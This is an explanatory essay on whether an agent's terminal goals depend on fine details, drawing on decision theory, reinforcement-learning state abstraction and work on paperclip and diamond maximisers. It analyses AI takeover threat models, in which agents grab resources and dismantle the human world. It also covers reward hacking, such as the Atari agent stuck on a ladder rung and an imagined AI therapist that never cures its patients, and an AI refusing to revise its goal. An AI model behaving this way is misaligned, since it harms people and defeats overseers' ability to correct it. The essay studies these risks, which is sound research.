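# Whether an agent's terminal goals depend on fine details of the world or only on coarse outcomes

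## What it means for a goal to depend on a detail

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how well it expects their results to serve its goals. People are agents, and some AI systems can also be described this way. An agent's terminal goals (also called "final goals") are the things it values for their own sake, while its instrumental goals are the things it values only because they help it get something else. Few agents have terminal goals that depend on every detail of the world. For example, a stamp collector may care whether a certain stamp is in the album but not how the dust lies on the cover.

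A terminal goal depends on a detail if, given two possible worlds that differ only in that detail, the agent prefers one of them for its own sake. Otherwise, the agent is indifferent between them.

A serious argument about AI depends on this test. It holds that a powerful AI might have terminal goals to which nearly every detail of the human world makes no difference, and so might dismantle that world without malice. The first step of the argument is easy to get wrong because "it does not care about this" sounds like "it will leave this alone".

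### Utility functions, microstates and features

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard model: the agent has a utility function over final outcomes and follows whichever strategy has the highest expected utility, that is, the highest average utility once each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. He stresses that this is an assumption about how the agent pursues its goals and not about what they are, since it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. (What an agent can expect to gain from a state onwards is a separate quantity, the value function.)

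The most detailed kind of outcome is a microstate, a complete description of the world at a moment. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the term "reductive utility" for the view that a utility function maps complete physical configurations to numbers. On that view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to contain a beauty-detector, some procedure for getting from quarks to beauty. Such a detector picks out a feature, which is a property that many different microstates can share, such as "there are five paperclips". The essay rejects reductive utility in favour of a framework in which agents value events directly, without having to assume that complete worlds exist. Under both views, an agent can give the same value to situations that differ in detail.

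In symbols, let *s* be a microstate, let *f* be a rule that turns each microstate into a description, and let *V* be a rule that gives each description a number. A goal is coarse when

U(s) = V(f(s))

and *f* gives many microstates the same description. If *f*(s₁) = *f*(s₂), then U(s₁) = U(s₂), and the agent is indifferent between the two. The second condition matters, because anyone can write any utility function in this form by letting *f* return the whole microstate unchanged. That choice of *f* is the finest one possible. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on programs that learn from reward, defines the scale: one description is finer than another if it makes more distinctions between states, and the coarsest of all maps every state onto a single one. An agent whose goal used the coarsest description would not care about anything.

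This formula is closely related to an axiom in economics. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) suppose that a person's preferences depend only on certain "motivationally salient" properties of the alternatives, and they take it as an axiom that the person is indifferent between alternatives with the same salient properties. Their example has four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not sweet and healthy or unhealthy. Someone who attends to both properties might rank all four. Someone who attends only to health is indifferent between the two healthy cakes and between the two unhealthy ones, and someone who attends to neither property is indifferent among all four. Dietrich and List mainly want to explain how preferences change when new properties become salient. If the list of properties is fixed and numbers replace the ranking, their axiom becomes the formula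 above.

Exact indifference is an idealisation, and there are looser versions. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013) puts states of the world into one category when, for each available action, their utilities differ by no more than a set tolerance. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* makes a related point about computable utility functions. If a full description of the world is an infinite string of bits, and a computer can work out the utility of any world to any desired accuracy, then the program must stop after reading finitely many bits. The remaining bits together can therefore shift the utility by no more than the permitted error. So in an infinite world, every computable utility function is nearly indifferent to almost all of the detail. The argument does not determine which bits matter, and in a finite world the utility could depend on every bit.

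### Ten coins

Ten coins in a row, each showing heads or tails, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, which can stand in for the microstates. If an agent's goal is about the exact sequence, and each sequence has a different value, the goal divides the arrangements into 1,024 classes. If the goal is about the number of heads, there are only 11 classes, one for each count from zero to ten. These 11 classes range in size from a single arrangement with ten heads to 252 arrangements with five.

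| Goal | Classes | Arrangements that count as best |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each exact sequence | 1,024 | 1 |
| As many heads as possible | 11 | 1 |
| Exactly five heads, nothing else counts | 2 | 252 |
| An even number of heads | 2 | 512 |
| First coin heads | 2 | 512 |

The goal in the second row, "as many heads as possible", is coarse because it ranks all 252 arrangements with five heads equally. Yet an agent that fully achieves it has fixed the position of every coin. A goal can therefore make few distinctions between arrangements and still leave no freedom once it is fully achieved.

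Now take the agent that wants exactly five heads. Suppose the row currently shows seven heads and each flip takes a little effort. The agent has no preference among the 252 acceptable arrangements, but it can reach 21 of them by turning over two of the seven heads, while the rest take at least four flips. So it will choose one of the 21. If two of the heads are easier to reach than the others, it will turn those over. This choice doesn't show a preference for the resulting arrangement, because all the acceptable arrangements have equal utility and even a small difference in effort is enough to determine which one the agent chooses.

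When several arrangements satisfy an agent's terminal goal equally well, the agent may also choose one because it is useful for another purpose. Suppose somebody has carefully laid out the ten coins in an alternating pattern, starting with heads. The row already has five heads, so an agent with nothing else to gain would leave it alone. But suppose also that a nearby drawer unlocks when the first five coins all show tails, and that the drawer holds something the agent can use. The agent then turns over six coins, leaving five tails followed by five heads, which still satisfies its terminal goal. It destroys the pattern not out of any dislike for it, but because it has no reason to give up anything, including the contents of the drawer, to keep it.

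*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes a simulated decision-maker that colours pixels under several scoring rules, with limits on how much information it can process. Under one rule, any pattern with exactly four coloured pixels scores 4 and everything else scores zero. Under a stricter rule, the score is the number of coloured pixels, but only if one row and one column stay entirely white. On a three-by-three grid, 126 patterns get full marks under the looser rule and only 9 do under the stricter one, all of them among the 126. When the decision-maker worked under the looser rule, it produced only patterns from those 9. The others scored just as well, but using a separate set of patterns for each rule would have taken more processing. This is a toy model whose designers put the processing limit in by hand, so it is not evidence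 about how large AI systems behave. It does show that an agent's indifference among outcomes can be a poor guide to which ones it will produce.

### Four things "coarse" can mean

People who call a goal coarse may mean any of four properties, and a goal can have one without the others.

The formula captures coarseness in the sense of making **few distinctions**. Even in this sense, there is no single scale from coarse to fine. With ten coins, "the number of heads" has 11 classes and "whether the first coin is heads" has 2, but neither is a coarser version of the other, because neither answer always determines the other. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* treats coarseness as a partial ordering, in which some pairs can't be ranked.

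A goal can depend on large-scale properties, such as the temperature of a room, or on microscopic ones, such as the position of one particular electron. A goal that sorts outcomes into only two classes can still be sensitive to small changes. The electron goal may have only two classes. The goal of getting an even number of heads in a row of coins also has two, and turning over any one coin moves the row from one class to the other.

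In physics, a macrostate is a class of microstates that look alike on a large scale. The philosopher David Wallace makes indifference within a macrostate an axiom in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), which concerns probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) quotes his justification that an agent has no practical control over which microstate it gets within a macrostate, and that preferences matter to the theory only so far as they show up in action. This is reasonable for human beings and ordinary matter, but it concerns what agents can do rather than what they value, and it would not hold for an agent that could place atoms one at a time.

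An agent that cares only about the final state, such as how the coins end up lying, will not mind what order it turned them in. Nor will it mind having broken a finger doing so, unless the finger's condition is part of the final state it values. Another agent might want never to have touched the third coin. Its goal depends on the history, which is the whole sequence of states, and two different histories can end in the same state.

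An agent might care about every speck of dust in one room and about nothing outside it. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with such a local goal could still endanger people who live elsewhere. A superintelligence that faced no serious rivals and cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, both to build computers that work out better uses of the planet and to build defences around it. He makes a similar point about goals that are limited in quantity. An agent that wants 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recount them, so long as the checks use up nothing it cares about and no other action looks better.

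The argument depends heavily on that last clause. If the paperclip agent had even a mild terminal preference for using less matter, it would eventually stop checking. Bostrom's examples show that a narrow terminal concern does not by itself keep an agent's activity narrow, but not that every agent with such a concern expands without limit.

### Which details can a goal depend on?

Nothing so far restricts *f*. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence need not restrict it either, so a clever agent could still care about silly distinctions. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples of possible goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. *AGI Safety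 Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adds that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily find such a goal dumb and take up art or human happiness instead.

The thesis may not hold for every mind. A very simple mind may lack the memory for very complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and motives are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

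Bostrom supports it with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about time, the calendar or who will be suffering, and his indifference is, in Parfit's phrase, "a bare fact". In the terms used above, his *f* drops the information about how much something hurts whenever the date is a future Tuesday.

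Parfit thinks this man is irrational because the man treats equal pains differently on the basis of a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line. He says the same of someone who gives generously to people less than a mile from his home and nothing to people a quarter of a mile further off. Parfit does not object to odd desires as such, and he approves of a wish that there should be parsley on the moon.

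This is compatible with the position of Bostrom, who takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. Bostrom needs only that the man could plan flawlessly around his strange preference, booking every painful appointment for a Tuesday, and Parfit's description allows this. A critic would have to show that skill in planning also makes an agent sensitive to which distinctions are arbitrary. Perhaps it does in some kinds of mind. Parfit's case is imaginary, so it can show that an agent could coherently combine skilled planning with an arbitrary preference, but not how often this would occur.

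If the terminal goal does not determine which of the 252 arrangements the agent picks, something else will, either an accident such as a locked drawer or an arrangement's usefulness to the agent. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney examines this claim for power in particular and finds some truth in it. He also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals, and he expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. For such an agent, usefulness can settle any detail to which its terminal goal is indifferent. Those details could include what happens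 to people, since Bostrom counts human beings among the physical resources.

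## A cake and a messy kitchen: terminal and instrumental goals

An agent can take great care over a detail without valuing it terminally. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an agent that wants to bake one chocolate cake and wants nothing else. The agent loses nothing if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake comes out and the leftover eggs lie smashed in a pool of milk.

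Before it can bake, though, the agent finds that it has no cocoa powder. Getting some is an instrumental goal, and the same accidents now matter. If the agent smashes the eggs in its rush to the shop, it can't make the cake even if it brings home cocoa. So the instrumental goal has an unstated condition, that the agent get the cocoa without ruining anything else the cake needs. The cake itself has no such condition because it serves no further goal.

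Wentworth and Lorell then suppose that the agent is a restaurant chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success, and that a customer has ordered the same cake. Baking it is now an instrumental goal, so the state of the kitchen afterwards matters. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so has reason to look after tools and ingredients that could be useful for many different dishes. Other chefs also use the kitchen, so if the first chef uses some eggs, he should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or somebody will waste time searching.

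### How friendly is an instrumental goal?

Wentworth and Lorell conclude from this that instrumental goals are friendlier than terminal ones. A chef who treats the cake as a means to the restaurant's success has reason to keep clean plates, counter space and money available to the other chefs, and even to wipe down a counter for them. The usual worry about instrumental convergence is that an agent will instead grab such resources because they are useful for most goals.

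Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend this beyond the kitchen. They admit that the chef might be happy to wrong a taxi driver in another city, who has no part in the restaurant. But if a few resources are useful for nearly every goal, an agent that avoids interfering with anyone's access to them will rarely get in anyone's way. They see this as a possible route to corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down. Their boldest suggestion is to build a mind with no terminal goal, whose highest goals are instrumental ones of this considerate kind.

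Several commenters objected. One pointed out that the other chefs are working towards the same end as the first. Agents who know they share an end will want to coordinate anyway, so the example may show only that colleagues cooperate. The same commenter predicted that an agent with only convergent instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only if this didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of terminal goals, and that any machines it built would be easy for others to use.

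Another commenter used cockroaches to illustrate a gap in that reply. The rules that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do very little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. Similarly, most of what people care about is not necessary for every possible goal. A mind that protected only what nearly all goals need would have reason to preserve sources of energy, but it is hard to see why it would preserve a breathable atmosphere.

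The consideration has limits even among colleagues. A head chef may close the restaurant for months to add tables, which serves the restaurant but stops every other chef from working. Other commenters raised policing and war, where one side's plan succeeds by wrecking the other's. Another argued that the arrangement fails once any agent has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to overpower everyone else, because other people's goals no longer constrain that agent.

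The first half of the argument still holds, because an agent pursuing an instrumental goal has some reason to protect whatever else the larger goal needs. The second half is much weaker, because that reason doesn't extend to things the larger goal doesn't need. Wentworth and Lorell list the exact form of an instrumental goal as an open research problem, and they offer no formal model or experiment showing that very different terminal goals would lead to the same constraints.

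### Reward, value and a vault

The sound half of the argument has a precise counterpart in reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn from reward. The field's standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

Reward is what a state gives by itself, and it plays the part of a terminal goal. The value function also counts what the agent can expect afterwards:

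V(s) = r(s) + γ × (the expected V of the next state, under the best action)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward r may depend on a single feature, but V depends on everything that affects how soon and how surely the agent can get the reward.

An agent wants only an open vault. The lock has four digit wheels, and the agent knows the code. In one step it can either set one wheel to any digit or pull the handle. An open vault gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other state gives 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth.

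| Wrong digits | Settings of the wheels | Reward now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 486 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2,916 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 0 | 0.59 |

While the vault is closed, all 10,000 settings of its wheels give the agent the same reward. Yet the agent will not pull the handle until all four digits are right, and if somebody nudges a wheel, it will put the wheel back. An observer who saw only this might think the agent valued the number for its own sake.

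The same is true of a restaurant kitchen, on a larger scale. The reward depends on the restaurant's success, while the value depends on the oven, the eggs and where the other chefs expect to find them. The less the chef knows about tomorrow's orders, the more features of the kitchen affect the value.

### When a detail can be ignored without loss

An agent can work out the value of a setting from the number of wrong digits, but it needs more information to choose an action. All 36 settings with one wrong digit are worth 0.81, and an agent that knew only that one digit was wrong could not tell which wheel to turn. The agent does not need to know which wrong digit a wheel is showing, because it can correct any of them in one step. It only needs to know which wheels are right, and there are just 16 possible combinations of right and wrong wheels.

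A rule that groups states in this way is a state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the earlier definitions together, and a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, reviews five types of abstraction from that work. The strictest of them, which Li and colleagues call model-irrelevance, is the same thing as bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if, for any two states s and s′ in the same group and for every action a,

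r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C

where P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group C. In words, each action brings the same immediate reward from both states and the same chances of landing in each group. An agent that sees only the groups can then do exactly as well as one that sees everything.

The 16 groups of vault settings pass this test. If the wheels could turn only one notch at a time, in either direction, the grouping would fail, because a wheel one notch off is closer to being right than a wheel four notches off. No two of the 10,000 settings would be bisimilar, since a series of turns that brings one setting to the code does not bring any other setting to it. This change to the lock's mechanism would make the agent track 10,000 settings instead of 16 groups, even though its terminal goal would be the same.

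*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a grouping of states that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. If this grouping is a bisimulation, the wallpaper can neither help nor hinder the agent, so the agent has no reason to strip it off or protect it from steam. If the agent could burn the wallpaper to heat the washing-up water, the grouping would no longer be a bisimulation, because the agent would have an option in a room with wallpaper that it lacked in a bare one.

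Bisimulation is a sufficient condition, but there are looser ones. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that an agent can merge states that fail the bisimulation test, provided that each action has the same value in all of them when the agent acts optimally afterwards. If these values differ by up to ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² by acting on the merged description. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds the loss for four ways of grouping states that are only nearly alike.

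The formula limits the loss to 200ε at γ = 0.9 and to 20,000ε at γ = 0.99, where the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The real loss may be far smaller, but the more patient agent has a weaker guarantee that it can safely ignore small differences, even if its terminal goal is just as coarse.

### Treating means as ends

All of this assumes that the agent already has the right reward. Often it has to learn the reward from people's choices, which reflect means as well as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone why she made it. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

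They build an environment with three states to show how much harm the confusion can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

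With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on completes a round in 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. The worst policy is to stop at the instrumental goal for good, which earns −1 per step. The value column below gives the extra reward an agent can expect from starting in each state instead of the common one.

| State | Reward | Value, compared with the common state |
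|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three, and its value is nearly the highest. Now let the agent learn a faulty reward that mixes the two columns:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With these numbers, a β of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent go to the instrumental goal and stay there. It collects a modest faulty reward at every step, and moving on would mean a long wait in the common state. Its performance under the true reward is then as bad as possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment the same thing happens however small the share of value in the mixture, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

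They also show how such a mixture could arise. In a common training method, people compare pairs of short sequences of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each sequence. Suppose that people also judge by where each sequence leads. The method then learns the value function itself, up to an added constant, if the comparisons are between single steps from the same starting point, link all the states together and are unlimited in number. In the three-state environment with ε = 1/15, a terminal reward of only about 1.1 is then enough to produce the worst outcome.

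The paper reports no new experiment but cites one by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top rung is useful, and the agent could do it repeatedly, whereas finishing the level ends the game and the reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. A system that had learned to value the one-minute successes for their own sake might never move past them, since a cured patient stops coming and the reward stops too.

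The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state environment. The paper predicts similar trouble when the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward and can freely revisit some state with high value but low reward. It concedes that its exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real systems. It also notes that rewarding progress isn't always harmful, since Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

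The result also bears on Wentworth and Lorell's idea of a mind with instrumental goals all the way up. The top rung was worth reaching because of the key, but once reaching the rung earned its own reward, the agent had no reason to fetch the key. An instrumental goal gets its considerate conditions from the goal above it, so it can lose them if it moves to the top. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that they would keep the conditions that many different top goals share, but then they need to show that such conditions exist and what they are.

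### What close attention is evidence of

Suppose the agent at the vault finds a key that also opens the door. Every setting of the wheels is now worth 0.9, since the key opens the vault whatever the wheels show. The digits have become what the computer scientists Jong and Stone call "policy irrelevant", meaning that the agent can act optimally without looking at them. It will stop correcting the wheels, and it may take them off the door if it needs scrap metal. Its terminal goal is the same as when it was guarding each digit.

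Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes this kind of dependence using Aristotle's idea of "hypothetical necessity", in which some conditions are necessary only given a certain end. The right code is necessary only if the vault is to open and the wheels are the only way in. People also drop means that no longer serve their ends. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. Similarly, people stopped keeping most working horses once they had cars.

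Some instrumental concern can last a long time. An agent may never find a better means, or may keep an old one in reserve because it is unsure what it will need. A restaurant chef, for example, has good reason to look after a pan that nobody has used for a month. But this concern depends on facts about the world that could change, and an agent that is good at finding new means is more likely than most to change them.

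An agent can also keep caring about a means after it stops being useful, if training rewarded the means itself. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biologists often explain the human appetites for food and play in this way, as desires that seem hardwired although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly. So an agent that takes care over the digits of a code might want the vault open, or it might have come to want the digits themselves, and it could behave identically in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to change what the digits are good for, for example by giving the agent the key to the vault and seeing whether it keeps dialling. Researchers have begun to run tests of this general kind on language models.

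## Paperclips and diamonds: goals stated in everyday terms

The coins and the vault came with a fixed list of details, so it was clear what the agent's goal referred to. Goals stated in everyday words are less clear. A goal about paperclips needs a definition of which arrangements of matter count as a paperclip before anyone can work out which details the goal depends on. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

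### Two paperclip maximisers

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence could have. Later, he describes well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The paper doesn't mention an AI built to run a factory, although people often picture one. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, retells the story with an enterprising paperclip company that happens to build the first real AI. In both versions, the goal uses the ordinary concept of a paperclip, the one people use when they look for a paperclip in a drawer.

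The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the factory story a distortion of the original example. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits him with first describing such an AI, on a mailing list, and says he did not mean it as a warning about careless instructions. In his version, the developers try to teach the AI something other than making paperclips, but the process leaves it with a utility function that nobody chose. That function assigns the most utility per unit of matter to a tiny molecular structure that happens to be shaped roughly like a paperclip.

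In alignment research, an outer alignment failure occurs when people give an AI the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure occurs when the AI ends up with a different goal from the one people tried to give it. Both descriptions assume that the AI ends up with a fixed goal, which trained systems may not have.

The goal of Bostrom's AI is defined in terms of paperclips, so what counts as a paperclip matters. An onlooker might call what Yudkowsky's AI makes "paperclips", but its goal could concern features that no human language has a word for. Even a coarse goal of this kind could determine the position of every atom, just as the goal of getting as many heads as possible determined the position of every coin.

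The two AIs might even build much the same thing. If paperclips of all sizes count equally, Bostrom's AI can get more of them from a kilogram of steel by making each one smaller. Whether it stops at the size of a desk paperclip or shrinks them to a few molecules depends on how small an object can be and still fit its concept of a paperclip.

### A sample paperclip and the dust on it

Petersen asks what would count as a paperclip. Do staples count, or C-clamps? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, would snap as soon as anyone used it, or exists only in a computer simulation? Does an ordinary paperclip count if nobody can ever use it because the AI is turning all the paper and people into more paperclips?

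If the programmers instead give the AI a paperclip to scan and tell it to make more things like that, they still have to specify what counts as "like that". Petersen asks whether likeness includes the sample's history or the dust particles on its surface.

In the formula U(s) = V(f(s)), the sample is one example of what should score well, which is not enough to determine *f*. If a paperclip had just ten yes-or-no properties, there would be 1,024 ways to choose which of them a copy must share, and a single sample would fit them all. More samples would help show that dust doesn't matter, because it differs from one paperclip to the next, but they would not show whether the properties common to all the samples matter. Every paperclip anyone could show the AI comes from Earth, is large enough to see, and belongs to a world with paper in it.

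Petersen concludes that even a slightly abstract goal involves too many fine-grained details for anyone to program them all in advance. This is convincing as a claim about explicit programming, but an AI that starts making things still has to decide which of them count toward its goal, whether or not anyone thought about that beforehand.

A good answer to what counts as a paperclip would not necessarily make the AI safe. Petersen points out that the AI would be much less threatening if something had to have a reasonable chance of being useful to count as a paperclip. But "useful" is also open to interpretation. The AI might keep a few sheets of paper and a machine to clip them, and decide that this gives every paperclip a reasonable chance of being useful.

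### Does a vague goal lead to ethics?

Petersen builds a more hopeful argument on the same point. If programmers can't write out a complex terminal goal in full, the AI has to learn the rest. Instrumental goals are comparatively easy to learn, because the agent can keep the ones that serve its further goal and drop the others. It can't test a terminal goal this way. If the agent corrects its terminal goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real terminal goal, and if it changes the goal without a standard, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

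Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard, meaning that an agent's beliefs and goals must fit together. He considers this requirement too formal to be a goal itself. An agent that believes a certain material doesn't exist, for example, can't coherently aim to make paperclips out of it, so its beliefs help specify its goal.

Petersen then argues that an agent must be coherent over time, since any plan relies on its future self to carry it out. But software can split and duplicate, so an AI would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal or, looking back, between itself and the people who set it to work. It would therefore consult its designers' purposes to find out what its goal is, see why people want paperclips, and aim to make useful ones. Since its designers' goals blend into other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's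 goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly is ethical reasoning.

The step from the AI to its designers is the weakest. An agent can know exactly why its makers wanted something without coming to want it too. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to reproduction, yet many use contraception. The lack of a sharp line between agents doesn't support this step much either, since two things can be very different without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight are.

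Bostrom also gives a reason why an AI might refuse to revise its goal. An AI whose top goal is X has no reason to make itself want Y instead, because that would make X less likely. Petersen could fairly reply that an AI with a vague goal has no definite X to protect yet, but something still has to fill in the details. Coherence alone allows many ways of filling them in, and Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

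Petersen also uses the philosopher Sharon Street's variation on Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. This is a good reason to doubt that she could plan flawlessly. But her problem arises because what she wants changes twice a week, and an AI that always wants paperclips doesn't have that problem.

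The argument would work for an AI that filled in the details of its goal according to what its designers meant. But somebody would have to build that standard in, and the good behaviour would then come from their success in doing so, not from the vagueness of the goal. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also admits an exception for simple goals that need no learning. If somebody could specify a prototype paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each to a stated tolerance, and if maximising copies of it were enough to produce a superintelligence, he says "we would still be in serious trouble".

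### A diamond maximiser with the wrong physics

Maximizing diamond looks like an ideal example of a simple goal. The article *diamond maximizer*, from the alignment website Arbital, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path through space and time. The diamonds' shape, location and use don't matter. Describing a program that would pursue this goal is an open problem, even with unlimited computing power.

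A companion article, *ontology identification*, explains why this is still very hard. An agent's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world, such as atoms or quantum fields. The article begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect what it senses. The best hypotheses presumably represent diamonds somehow, but each is an arbitrary program, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Asking for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because the agent could just arrange for its webcam to show them.

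In the article's next scenario, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and the utility function counts the type 6 objects bonded to exactly four others.

Suppose the agent now sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would probably conclude that carbon atoms had always consisted of a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons. The agent can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses includes a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its webcam. So it tries to make more diamond in that classical universe, and it isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

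This agent cares only about diamonds made of carbon atoms that have no parts. The programmers did not intend this restriction and had no reason to think of it, since they knew of no other kind of carbon atom.

The article calls the common-sense step that the agent can't take "utility rebinding", and treats it as an open problem. According to the article, the problem is likely to appear long before an AI discovers new physics. A practical agent would model an aeroplane as wings when it did aerodynamics and as atoms when it did chemistry. If the agent found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, it would have to locate its goal again in the new representation.

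### De Blanc's procedure for translating a goal

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and proposes a method for resolving such crises in a simple class of models.

His models resemble Markov decision processes without the reward. Each has a finite number of states. The agent doesn't observe the state directly, but what it senses after each action depends on the new state. A model consists of a table of transition probabilities, Tˣ, for each action *x*, and a table of sensor probabilities, A. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

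1. Look for a map φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a map ψ that translates in the other direction. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.)
2. Score each pair of maps by how well either model can stand in for the other. To test the old model, start from a state of the new model, translate it with φ, predict the result of an action with the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensations.
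3. Choose the maps with the smallest total error.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ matches it with, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the total error is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The version above follows his description in words.) The method is a looser relative of bisimulation, because it looks for the best available match between two models where bisimulation demands a perfect one.

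De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end, but then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

His program started from random maps and gradually improved them. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It split the new corridor's middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3.

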